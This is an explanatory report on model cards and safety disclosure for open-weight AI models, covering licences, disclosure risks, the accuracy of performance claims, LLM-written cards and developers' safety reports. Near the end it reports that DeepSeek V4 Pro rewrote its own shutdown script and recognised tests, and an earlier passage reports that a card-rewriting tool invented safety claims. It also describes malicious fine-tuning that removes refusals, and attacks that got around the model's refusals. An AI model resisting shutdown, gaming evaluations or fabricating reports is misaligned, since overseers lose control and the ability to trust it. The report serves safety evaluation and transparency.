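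The safety card makes benchmark scores optional and gives more weight to provenance. It also covers how the model responded to direct harmful requests, paraphrases, role-play and gradual escalation, so it addresses both omissions. One weakness is that it has checklists for medical, legal and financial advice, self-harm and child safety, but no entry for tests related to chemical or biological weapons, which Hugging Face's template also lacks. Another is that the form is several pages long, and developers already leave much of the existing, shorter template blank. Chae and colleagues accept that too many disclosure items can crowd out useful information, but argue that model card readers have the technical ability to cope with more detail than ordinary consumers.

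### Licences that conflict with use policies

A card can warn about a dangerous use, but a developer who wants to forbid it needs an acceptable use policy, and usually a licence that makes the policy binding. Of the 500 models that Chae and colleagues examined, 307 (61.4%) had permissive licences, mostly Apache 2.0 or MIT, which let people use, change and redistribute a model for almost any purpose. Of the 106 models with a use policy, 89 had a custom licence that includes restrictions, and 17 were Google Gemma models, which have a separate policy.

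Meta made its use policy for Llama 4 part of the licence, so anyone who breaks the policy can lose the right to use the model.

Usage policies and licences can conflict, as they do for Alibaba's Qwen models, which make up 19.2% of the sample. Alibaba's website has a usage policy that prohibits harmful, illegal and deceptive uses, and covers high-risk applications and the protection of minors. But Alibaba released most of the models under Apache 2.0, and neither the licence nor the cards mention the policy.

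Chae and colleagues trace the conflict to the terms of Apache 2.0. The licence grants broad rights to use and modify the work for any purpose. Its conditions for redistribution, such as keeping copyright notices, do not include obeying a use policy. Users also don't have to sign or accept anything that might add further terms. Someone who uses Qwen for a purpose that Alibaba prohibits can therefore argue that the licence allows it. Other laws still apply, but Alibaba may have no contract to enforce.

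The missing link to the policy further weakens Alibaba's position. American courts have generally been reluctant to enforce terms that a website merely links to unless the user had reasonable notice of them, and a person who downloads Qwen from Hugging Face may never visit Alibaba's website. The policy's penalties include warnings and removal, which can work against a customer of an online service but have little effect on someone with a copy of the weights.

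For this reason, Chae and colleagues did not count Qwen's policy. Including it would raise the share of models with a policy from 21.2% to about 40%. The lower figure better reflects what readers can learn from the cards, and the higher one is the share of models whose developers have at least decided which uses to prohibit.

Derived models can inherit several sets of licence terms. DeepSeek has released smaller models that it made by training other developers' models on the outputs of its own. According to Chae and colleagues, both the MIT licence and the base model's licence apply to these models. A user who reads only "MIT" could miss the base model's restrictions. The relabelled Gemma derivatives that Laufer and colleagues found pose a similar problem.

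Chae and colleagues propose a version of Apache 2.0 for AI models that attaches a use policy and requires people who redistribute a model to pass on its card. This would remove the contradiction, but developers could no longer call their models "open source" in the usual sense, because the accepted definition forbids restrictions on fields of use. The licence might also be hard to enforce. Open-source licences rest on copyright, and courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights, since it normally requires a human author.

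### Whether safety disclosure helps attackers

A card that describes a model's safeguards helps responsible users choose a well-protected model, but it could equally help offenders find a poorly protected one. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), of Carnegie Mellon University and the child-safety organisation Thorn, make this point about AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*. Researchers who want fuller cards usually assume that their readers mean well, and the paper questions that assumption for CSAM.

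Very few cards for image and video generators report evaluations aimed at child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Kale and colleagues checked the public documentation of 14 popular generators. Five had no card: Runway's Gen 4.5, xAI's Grok Imagine, Midjourney, Pika and Luma. Of the other nine, only the cards for OpenAI's Sora and Sora 2 reported such evaluations. The card for OpenAI's older DALL·E 3 covered explicit content in general. Google's cards for Imagen 4 and Veo 3.1 reported nothing on children, explicit content or CSAM, and neither did the followers' cards for FLUX.1, DeepSeek's Janus, SDXL and Z-Image. Kale and colleagues note that a developer may have safeguards that it does not document.

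The law partly explains why cards omit child safety results. In the United States it is illegal to generate CSAM intentionally, even to test a safeguard, so developers test related but legal concepts or avoid the subject, and no standard test set exists. A blank entry for child safety may reflect this restriction, which does not apply to bias testing.

The objection is strongest for open-weight models, because a developer cannot fix a weakness in copies that people have already downloaded. Most AI-generated abuse material also comes from open models. Parts of the safety card proposed by Chae and colleagues would be risky for these models, because developers filling it in would describe an effective way to bypass the safeguards and how much effort it takes.

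But disclosure probably adds less danger than this suggests. Offenders already share techniques and can test a downloaded model privately. They also use simple software to retrain open models on abuse material, so they do not need a model that is weak from the start. Kale and colleagues give no example of an offender who chose a model by reading its card. A card could still save an inexperienced offender some time, and the harm to children is severe enough that even a small effect matters.

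A developer could respond by publishing results but not methods. In the card, it might state which kinds of request it tested, who ran the tests and how often the safeguards held, but leave out the prompts that defeated them. Readers could then compare models without learning how to attack them. This compromise works better for a model that performs well. If a developer reports that safeguards failed in 40% of tests, an offender learns which model to try, even without the prompts. Outsiders also can't repeat the tests, so they have to trust the developer's figures.

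Another response is to stop releasing models that lack safeguards. Kale and colleagues argue that disclosing safety measures is effective only if developers are required to have them in place before release, which they currently are not. With such a requirement, developers would have fewer serious weaknesses to disclose in a card.

Sensitive results could also go to a restricted audience. Kale and colleagues want governments to create secure ways for vetted institutions to test models for this capability, and developers to work with outside teams before release. The public card could then name the institution and state whether the model passed. Kale and colleagues also want governments to require developers to disclose whether they filtered CSAM from their training data. This disclosure would help buyers and regulators but give offenders little practical help. The same is true of most of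 what cards now omit, including the names of the models used to develop a new one and a link to the use policy.

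## Whether cards are accurate and whether writing them is rewarded

A developer can fill in every section of a card and still get the facts wrong. Checking a performance claim requires downloading the model and running it, which is more work than checking which sections a card includes. Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025), in *Model Hubs and Beyond*, tested 500 sentiment-analysis models this way, which classify text as positive, negative or neutral, and concluded that about 88% of developers overstate their models' performance. That figure needs heavy qualification, but many of the scores on these cards are probably a poor guide to how the models perform on new text.

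### Claimed and measured performance

Kadasi and colleagues identified 1,207 such models on Hugging Face in August 2024 and studied the 500 with the most downloads. Four annotators compared each card with the platform's template and marked 39 elements as fully covered, partly covered or missing. Their 78,000 annotations recorded only how complete the cards were, and the team measured the models' performance separately.

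Most of the cards left out basic information. About 81% lacked details of the model, 80% lacked details of training, 74% had nothing on evaluation and 96% had nothing on bias, risks and limitations. For 23% of the models, the team could not tell what the output meant, because the model returned labels such as "LABEL_0" and nothing explained which sentiment each label stood for.

Almost no card named the data its developer had tested the model on, so the team checked the claims by running the models on three public datasets of tweets, Amazon reviews and financial news. It then compared the models' F1 scores with those on the cards. The F1 score combines how often a model's verdicts are right with how many of the real cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. About 88% of the models scored lower than their cards reported.

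Suppose a card reports a score of 0.90 on an unnamed set of hotel reviews, and the model scores 0.70 on tweets. The comparison usefully shows that the reported score does not carry over to another kind of text, but the developer may still have reported the hotel result without exaggeration.

Language is another problem. At least a quarter of the 100 most downloaded models in the sample have a language other than English in their names, such as Arabic, Japanese or Swedish. Kadasi and colleagues give a German model as an example of a popular model that performs poorly, since it ranked 12th by downloads but 266th on the easier tweets. But the tweets were in English, and a model built for German could hardly do well on them.

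The 88% is also based on a minority of the sampled models. About 60% had no reported score, and the team excluded others that used a different measure or failed to run. That left at most 200 models, so the team found a shortfall in no more than about 176 of the 500.

The team tested the models on the complete datasets, including the portions meant for training. About 55 developers had disclosed training on one of these datasets, so their models had probably seen some of the answers already, and their measured scores may be too high.

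A further test used 1,000 comments that the team collected from Reddit forums about ten Asian countries and labelled itself. The models' average F1 score was 0.41, compared with 0.74 on their cards. Guessing at random among three equally common classes would give about 0.33. The test was hard. The comments were full of slang and sarcasm, and the four people who labelled them agreed only moderately (0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Still, someone who relied on the 0.74 to choose a model for political comments would get much worse results than expected, and couldn't foresee this from a card that doesn't name its test data.

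The 88% figure can't be generalized to large language models, which Kadasi and colleagues left out because they lacked the computing resources to test them. A sentiment classifier does one job, and its developer often reports one score on private or unnamed data, whereas developers of large language models usually report results on many named public tests, which outsiders can repeat.

Those results can also mislead in other ways, for example if the training data contained the test questions. Chae and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Jiang and others of how models from Hugging Face are reused, which found a gap between developers' claims and performance in independent use. Readers therefore have reason to distrust a score without a named test, whatever the size of the model, but it is unknown how often developers overstate the scores of large models. A check of sentiment scores also does not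 show whether developers report safety results accurately.

### An experiment with 42 cards

Developers would have a practical reason to write better cards if better cards led more people to use their models. Liang and colleagues, who also ran the 2022 scan of Hugging Face, tested this by adding cards to other people's models. They chose 42 of the 5,000 most downloaded models, all created in 2021 or 2022 and with either no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the team, a Hugging Face employee with a background in AI research, wrote the new cards, which averaged about 597 words and took about 40 minutes each.

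The team uploaded 26 cards in the week of 7 November 2022 and the other 16 a week later. It compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the uploads. The control group was 92 models chosen at random from those that met the same conditions, and the team left their cards unchanged. It divided each model's downloads by that model's earlier average to keep the most popular models from dominating the result.

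The analysis is a difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the control group from the change in the group with new cards. This removes influences that affect both groups equally, such as a general rise in traffic. The two batches gave different answers:

- **First batch (26 models):** downloads rose by 2.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.5% to 5.9%. They rose by 2.4% in the control group, so the estimated effect is −0.2 percentage points, or practically nothing.
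- **Second batch (16 models):** downloads rose by 29.0%, with an interval from 10.6% to 47.5%. The control group showed no significant change.

Liang and colleagues' suggestion that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch is not very convincing. Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and it should have reduced downloads of the control models too. The second batch had only 16 models, so a surge of interest in a few could account for much of the increase. A simple average across all 42 models gives a rise of about 12%, but the team reports no combined estimate, and averaging two such different results means little.

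The experiment is still better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of existing models, because researchers changed the cards while the models stayed the same. It suggests that a detailed card sometimes increases downloads in the short term. It cannot show which part of the card attracted users, because every model received a whole card at once. Liang and colleagues call for larger randomised studies.

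### Instructions for use and information about safety

Wu and colleagues measured 31 features of 66,909 models on Hugging Face in February 2026 to find what distinguishes popular models from unpopular ones. They compared the top 10% with the bottom 80%, once by downloads and once by likes. Popular models had longer cards, more code examples, and more links to GitHub and to research papers.

These differences are consistent but small. In a random pair of one popular and one unpopular model, the popular one would have the longer card about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if length and popularity were unrelated. Wu and colleagues then trained a program to distinguish the two groups using 26 of the features together. Given one model from each group, it correctly ranked them by downloads about 86% of the time. Card length contributed the most, but scrambling the lengths lowered the program's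 success by only 3.5 percentage points.

Chae and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's downloads and the number of safety and governance keywords on its card. Downloads accounted for less than 1% of the variation in keyword counts (R² < 0.01). Popular models from DeepSeek, Mistral and OpenAI's gpt-oss family appeared among both the sparsely and the extensively documented. A model's developer was a better guide to its safety text than its download count.

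| Study | Models | What the researchers measured | Relationship with popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 42 with new cards, 92 controls | Effect of adding a whole card | Downloads up 29.0% in one batch, no effect in the other |
| Wu and colleagues | 66,909 with at least two likes | Length, code examples, links and other features | Small positive differences |
| Kadasi and colleagues | 500 sentiment models | Share of template elements fully covered | Rank correlation of 0.62 with downloads |
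| Chae and colleagues | 500 most downloaded models | Number of safety and governance keywords | R² below 0.01 |

These results may mean that users reward instructions and ignore safety information, but the studies differ in other ways that could produce the same pattern. The explanation is plausible because a working code example saves a developer time on the first day, whereas a list of harmful outputs may only matter after a product is in use, and might even deter a customer.

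The range of popularity is probably the most important difference between the samples. Every model in Chae and colleagues' sample was among the most popular 0.02% on the platform. In Kadasi and colleagues' sample, the first 100 of the 500 models had over 99.99% of the downloads. A relationship that is obvious across a wide range of popularity can disappear among models that all have large audiences. The low R² therefore does not show that safety text is unrelated to popularity on Hugging Face as a whole.

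The keyword count also includes many false matches, and random errors like these tend to weaken any correlation. Card length and the number of links are much easier to measure accurately.

Wu and colleagues read 18 popular cards and found text on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them, but they did not measure safety sections or read a matching set of unpopular cards. Liang and colleagues had earlier made a similar comparison and found that limitations sections were more than twice as common on the cards of the 100 most downloaded models as on cards in general. Popular models therefore don't seem to lack warnings, but this does not mean that the warnings attracted anyone.

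The three observational studies also do not show that longer cards cause popularity. A well-known company or university can attract users by its name and has staff to write documentation. Wu and colleagues controlled for the type of organisation, but not for other aspects of a developer's reputation. Popularity can also lead to longer cards, since a developer whose model attracts users has more reason to explain it. Many downloads come from scripts and applications that fetch a model automatically, without anyone reading the card.

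A thorough model card is a weak sign of a good model. Kadasi and colleagues found that models with fuller cards performed only slightly better on public datasets, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.23 where the result was statistically significant.

A direct test would give similar models different cards, some with only instructions and others with safety results as well, and compare the models' use. None of these studies did this. For now, the evidence gives developers a modest reason to write a longer, more practical card and no clear commercial reason to add safety tests. Chae and colleagues suggest that platforms could create such a reason by offering verification badges, including safety in leaderboards, or displaying well-documented models more prominently.

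### Cards written by language models

Making cards faster to write might help where developers gain little from writing them. About 750,000 models on Hugging Face had no README file at the end of 2025. Liang and colleagues' expert needed 40 minutes per card. At that rate, writing the missing cards would take about 500,000 hours, or 250 years of full-time work. A language model can draft a card far more quickly from material the developer has already produced.

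In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) had a language model write cards for 48 models. They started with the 1,000 most popular models on Hugging Face and kept only original models with English cards of at least 1,000 words, at most one from each organisation. They removed each model's existing card and gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the remaining text files and any associated research paper. They instructed it to fill in a template based on Mitchell and colleagues', cite a file for every piece of information, and write "Insufficient information" where the files lacked the answer.

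The generated cards closely resembled the ones people had written, with an average similarity of 0.9 on a scale where 1 means nearly the same meaning. This measure is too coarse to detect a wrong number in an otherwise accurate sentence, so the team also had other language models check each section against the source files. Two models judged every card, and a third settled disagreements. The models found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards. Most of the others had one faulty section, and none had more than three.

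About 60% of the errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as the wrong size for a dataset. Another 23% were guesses that the files did not support. Some errors came from the developers' own files, which contradicted each other. The research paper for BigScience's BLOOM lists 250,680 vocabulary entries, while the model's configuration file lists 250,880. OpenAI's Whisper has a similar conflict over the format of its audio input, and a careful human writer could easily repeat either mistake.

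These accuracy figures have two weaknesses. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the cards and was also one of the judges, and the team did not check by hand whether the sections marked as wrong really were. The test also checks cards only against the developer's files, so if a paper overstates a model's performance, a card that repeats the claim counts as correct.

Zhang and colleagues tested ten language models on a larger scale with their MetaGAI benchmark. It contains 2,541 sets of documents, each made up of a research paper, a GitHub page and a Hugging Face page about the same model or dataset. The language model writes a card from the paper alone, and Zhang and colleagues compare it with a reference card based on all three documents.

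Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, performed best. The model cards it wrote scored 4.55 out of 5 for quality and included 78.6% of the fields filled in the reference cards. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini scored 4.28 for quality but filled in only 21.6% of those fields, so a well-written card can still omit most of the information in the reference card.

Language models drafted and edited the reference cards in this test and also assigned the quality scores. The winning Qwen model had also selected the evidence for the reference cards, which may have given it an advantage. Two doctoral students rated a sample of 100 reference cards well above unedited drafts, but their individual ratings agreed only moderately. The quality scores are more useful for comparing fields within a card than for measuring absolute quality.

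Generated cards were weakest where the writer has to interpret or infer. In Toma and colleagues' test, the generated cards differed most from the original cards on recommendations, caveats and the reasons for choosing the data. In MetaGAI, the language models filled in over 70% of the expected content on model details and performance, but less than half on ethical considerations. When the sources contained nothing about ethics, different models tended to produce similar placeholder text.

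Toma and colleagues saw a worse failure in a related tool meant only to rearrange an existing card under standard headings. Its instructions expressly forbade new content, but it added unsupported material to the ethics section of 15 of the 48 cards. For DeepSeek-V2-Chat, it inserted broad statements about safety practices that were not in DeepSeek's own card, and a reader could not tell them from real disclosures.

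Both studies used models from 2025. Newer models would probably copy numbers more accurately and invent less, but that would not fix the main problem, which is missing evidence. When Toma and colleagues withheld the research papers, 23 of the 26 affected cards had no performance results for individual factors, such as separate groups of users. All 26 lacked results for combinations of factors, such as age and gender together, which Mitchell and colleagues had wanted every card to include. Even among the 48 original cards, chosen because they were unusually detailed, 44 had no such results.

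If a developer never measured how often a model complies with requests for dangerous help, a tool that generates model cards has no file to take the answer from. The tool can only be accurate by leaving the field blank, but a less reliable one will fill it with a plausible sentence about responsible use. Zhang and colleagues advise treating generated cards as drafts for a person to check. That person would need to be the developer or someone else who knows which tests were run.

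An AI agent with access to a model's weights could go further and produce new evidence by running some of the missing tests itself. The difficulty would depend on the test. Kadasi and colleagues ran hundreds of small classifiers on public datasets, which is fairly easy to automate. But a trial of whether a model helps novices with biological weapons needs human participants, specialists and secure handling of the results, which a program that writes documentation can't provide to a hobbyist.

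## Safety documents published by followers

Several followers test their models for safety, or pay others to do so, and publish at least some of the results. Their documents vary in length and format, but readers can compare them by asking five questions. Did the developer publish a safety report with the model? Which risks did it test? Did it give its methods and results? Did it test the model without the safeguards used in its online service? Did outsiders also test the model?

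Testing without those safeguards matters most for open-weight models, since people who download the weights do not get the safeguards with them.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI faced the same problem when it released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, so its work is a good reference for followers. A model learns to refuse requests during training, and anyone who has the weights can train it to stop refusing. A developer that tests only the version it releases may therefore underestimate what an attacker could do with the model.

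Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to find the upper limit of gpt-oss's risks by acting as the attacker. They retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system.

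The retrained models performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" capability level in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could already do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier.

OpenAI reported in the model card that the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, did not reach the High level even after retraining. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed. OpenAI also reported that on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the retrained gpt-oss without special training.

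OpenAI ran the tests, interpreted the results and decided whether to release the model's weights. It shared an early draft and preliminary results with outside reviewers, including METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR reviewed the method but did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. The experiments covered two of the three risk categories in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and left out AI self-improvement.

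### Thinking Machines' Inkling

Thinking Machines, an American company led by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. The model is open-weight and has 975 billion parameters. In *Inkling*, a post on a widely read software blog, Willison (2026) described the model card as much shorter than those of other American AI companies. The card linked to an even shorter document on training data, in which Willison found almost nothing of interest.

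Thinking Machines later published a fuller account of its safety work, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The company reports that it tested Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small, in three ways.

The company's internal tests covered weapons and hacking, a broad range of other misuse, and harmful requests in text, images and audio. The tests of harmful requests paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones in 17 languages, so a model that refused anything suspicious would do badly.

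Four outside organisations had access to the model before release. Scale AI looked for violations of the developer's rules for the model, and Handshake AI tested conversations about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model had detected that it was being tested.

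Finally, Thinking Machines retrained both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated its tests on weapons and hacking. These versions gave no help beyond what existing open-weight models offer.

As Thinking Machines describes it, this test was milder than OpenAI's because it only removed the models' refusals, whereas OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to become better at the dangerous tasks. An attacker with money and expertise could do both. The Inkling result is therefore good evidence about attackers who remove the refusals, but weaker evidence about those who teach the model new skills.

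The account's larger weakness is its lack of scores. Thinking Machines reports that Inkling's results were "in line with other open-weight models", but readers cannot tell which models it means, how close the results were or how often Inkling complied with harmful requests. The company covered more kinds of risk than the gpt-oss study and used more outside testers, but its account is less useful to someone choosing a model.

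Inkling's safety record also depends partly on another company. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the final phase of training used data generated by open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Chae and colleagues want developers to record this kind of influence in a safety card.

### Moonshot's Kimi K3 and the government assessment

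Moonshot released Kimi K3 through its online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In between, two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking, but it gave the public independent evidence about the model before anyone could download the weights.

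One test used a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where an attacker has to complete 32 steps across four sections of the network. The evaluators gave the model its first foothold. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. This shows that the model can sometimes succeed, but with only ten attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

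The network was also easier to attack than a real one because nobody was defending it. The evaluators concluded that K3 could attack small, vulnerable and weakly defended business systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

K3 did much worse on a test of exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. According to The Decoder, neither K3 nor GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, produced a full exploit on any of 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so on 20. But K3's safeguards did not block offensive hacking work, so the model's lack of skill, rather than its refusals, limited what an attacker could do with it.

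Unlike Moonshot, the two institutes had no commercial stake in how the model looked. They could also run the same tests on competing models, which gives their scores a point of comparison that a company's in-house result lacks. The assessment was preliminary and does not cover biological weapons, child safety or deception.

Governments also choose which models to test. UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each may have been the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it was released. This is a sensible use of limited staff, but it means less prominent developers can't expect their models to be tested in the same way.

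### Reduced hacking ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro

The July assessment was out of date within about three months. In October, Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as K3 with much more training. The two models differ considerably in what they can do.

For this release, Moonshot limited the model's hacking ability. It removed hacking-related data from the training text and reinforcement learning environments but kept general coding skills, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), a news report. The company said it did not want to publish weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability.

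*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the change lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The effect was modest. The model's predecessor had scored 33%, so the change removed about a sixth of the gain. The released model fails twice as many tasks as the unrestricted version (19% against 9.5%), but it is far more capable than the model the governments had tested.

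Moonshot measured all this itself. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls the announcement a launch post rather than a technical report, though one with an unusually frank section on how the company measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits. Maier adds that nobody outside Moonshot could check the figures until the weights were public. The weights are now on Hugging Face under a custom licence (Moonshot AI, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*), so outsiders can test the released model. They cannot repeat the comparison with the unrestricted version unless Moonshot publishes that too, which would defeat the purpose of restricting the model.

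The result bears on whether a developer can remove dangerous abilities without making the model worse at everything else, a question Thinking Machines raises in its essay. The company thinks this might work for biology, where much of the relevant knowledge consists of specific protocols and experimental results that a model has to learn from text. It cites research in which filtering such material out of the training data lowered scores on harmful tasks and left unrelated abilities intact.

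Hacking looks like a harder case. A model that can find and repair bugs in a large program already has much of what it needs to exploit them, and Moonshot was trying to improve K3's coding while limiting its hacking ability. A score of 81% after the removal would be consistent with heavy overlap between the two skills. Another possible explanation is that K3 had already learned a lot about hacking before the extra training began.

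Someone could also try to restore the missing skill by training the downloaded model on hacking exercises. A developer can test how much effort this takes by maliciously fine-tuning its own model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This test is especially important for developers that rely on removing data, because the removal protects nobody if a few days of training can undo it.

### DeepSeek from R1 to V4 Pro

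Of the followers considered here, DeepSeek has changed its documentation the most. The Foundation Model Transparency Index found that DeepSeek published no risk test results when it released R1 in January 2025. In September 2025, DeepSeek published a revised account of R1 in the journal *Nature*, with safety tests in the supplementary material. It rated the safety of the model on its own as moderate, about the same as a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and better when combined with the company's filtering system. These results were useful, but they came eight months after people began downloading the model.

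DeepSeek paid an outside organisation, Concordia AI, to test a later model, V4 Pro 0813. Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing and works on AI safety, designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results. Its report, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), covers hacking, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek agreed the fee in advance and had no power to revise or veto the findings.

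Concordia compared V4 Pro with its predecessor and with GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It found that V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were weaker than those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas. The model could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests and could help with practical problems such as troubleshooting laboratory work.

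V4 Pro's safeguards were a bigger concern than its capabilities. When Concordia's testers adapted their attacks to get around the model's refusals, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. External guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points. With them, V4 Pro matched or outperformed comparable open-weight models.

News coverage focused on a different result. In 40% of relevant cases without guardrails, and 12% with them, the model rewrote a script that would have shut it down. Concordia advises caution about this result because the model often showed signs of recognising well-known tests, including the shutdown test. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use, where the rate could be higher or lower.

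Concordia tested DeepSeek's model through its programming interface, without access to the model's internals. It could switch the guardrails off, but this kind of testing does not show what the model could do after an attacker retrained it. The gpt-oss and Inkling studies go further on that question.

The assessment also came late. According to *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026), the model was released on 13 August and the assessment is dated 25 November, nearly 15 weeks later. Anyone who downloaded the model in between had to choose safeguards without knowing how much the model depended on them.

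### DeepSeek's three release tiers

On 3 December 2026, about a week after Concordia's assessment, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. It is the company's first safety framework. The Future of Life Institute's experts had earlier given DeepSeek an F for not having one. DeepSeek intends to keep releasing open weights, but it will now approve online service and open weights separately. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that a model approved for the website may not be approved for download.

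DeepSeek's risk management policy covers hacking, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in a given channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a report by the Chinese business news service Yicai, 刘 (2026) illustrates the difference between ability and tendency with the example of a model that could deceive people but is not inclined to.

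DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers by comparing it with two reference groups, the strongest open-weight models and the frontier models that other companies offer through controlled services:

- **L1:** the model is below the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may offer it online and publish the weights once it has passed the applicable safety assessment.
- **L2:** the model matches or exceeds the strongest open-weight model but is below the frontier group. DeepSeek must analyse how close it comes to the company's red lines, meaning outcomes it treats as unacceptable. It must also apply its mitigations strictly, favouring those that still work after release, and consider releasing the model in stages. The company's ethics committee has to approve the release of the weights.
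- **L3:** the model matches or exceeds the frontier group. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless its analysis documents a sufficient safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines.

According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek assigns the tier separately for each area. A model could therefore be L1 for biology and L3 for hacking. All candidates for open release must also be tested without service-level safeguards.

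Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 50 on a set of hacking tests and the frontier group scores 80. A new DeepSeek model would be L1 if it scored 45, L2 if it scored 60, and L3 if it scored 85. If a competitor published the weights of a model that scored 65, the DeepSeek model that scored 60 would drop from L2 to L1. DeepSeek could then release it with fewer checks, even though it would be as dangerous as before.

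This could soon happen. Kimi K3.1 Pro is much better at hacking than K3 on Moonshot's own test, and its weights are public. If DeepSeek includes it in the open-weight reference group, the L1 limit for hacking will presumably rise.

V4 Pro 0813 shows how much L1 might allow. Concordia placed its capabilities below those of the best open-weight models in every area, which would seem to make it L1 throughout. DeepSeek could then publish such a model without analysing the red lines or asking the committee, even though determined attacks overcame its refusals. The reason for allowing this is that the model adds little to what people can already download. But the tiers depend mainly on capability, so a weakly protected model can stay in the lowest one.

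The committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts. Its members judge their own employer's product, much as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does. Yicai questions whether such voluntary promises will hold when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

### What DeepSeek has promised to publish

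A policy describes what a company intends to do rather than what it found in testing. DeepSeek's tiers set out how the company will treat a model that is good at hacking, but not how good any particular model is. Readers can easily mistake a detailed policy for evidence of careful testing.

The policy does include promises about future reports. According to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, the fullest press account of the document, DeepSeek will publish a model card with every general-purpose model and a technical report where appropriate. These documents will cover at least:

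- the model's name, version, release date and provider
- its architecture, size, context length and the types of input and output it handles
- distribution channels and licence terms
- intended uses and known limitations
- the data used at each stage of training, and how the company handled personal information in it
- confirmation that DeepSeek evaluated the model under the policy, with the risk areas, a summary of the results, the main conclusions and the reasons for the release decision

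The last item would matter most because it would include outside evaluations and give readers information that neither R1's original documents nor most cards on Hugging Face provide. Its usefulness would depend heavily on how DeepSeek interprets "summary". A table of scores with and without safeguards would let a business compare models. A single sentence stating that the risks were acceptable could also count as a summary, but it would be about as useful as the general disclaimers on many existing cards.

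For its internal records, DeepSeek will estimate how severe and how likely each harm is, how uncertain the estimate is and why, how much the release adds to existing risk, and how much it contributes to cumulative risk. It will also record the safety margin for an L3 model internally. Outsiders may therefore have to take the company's word on its most consequential decisions. 程 lists how to quantify the margin among the remaining problems.

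The policy provides for licence and use terms that cover the harms in all four risk areas, but DeepSeek releases its weights mainly under the permissive MIT licence. Unless DeepSeek changes the licence, it may face the same conflict as Alibaba with its Qwen models.

### The releases compared

The table lists the answers to the five questions for each release. "Unclear" means that the company documents and news reports cited above are not enough to answer the question.

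| Release | Safety report at release | Risks tested | Methods and results | Tested without service safeguards | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, August 2025) | Model card and research paper | Biological and chemical risks, hacking | Both | Yes, and after training for dangerous skills | Outsiders reviewed the method |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines, July 2026) | Short model card; fuller account later | Weapons, hacking, general misuse, vulnerable users, loss of control | Methods in outline; conclusions without scores in the later account | Yes, and after training away refusals | Four organisations, before release |
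| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, July 2026) | Unclear | Hacking, by the UK and US governments | Both, from the governments | Unclear | Two government institutes, before the weights came out |
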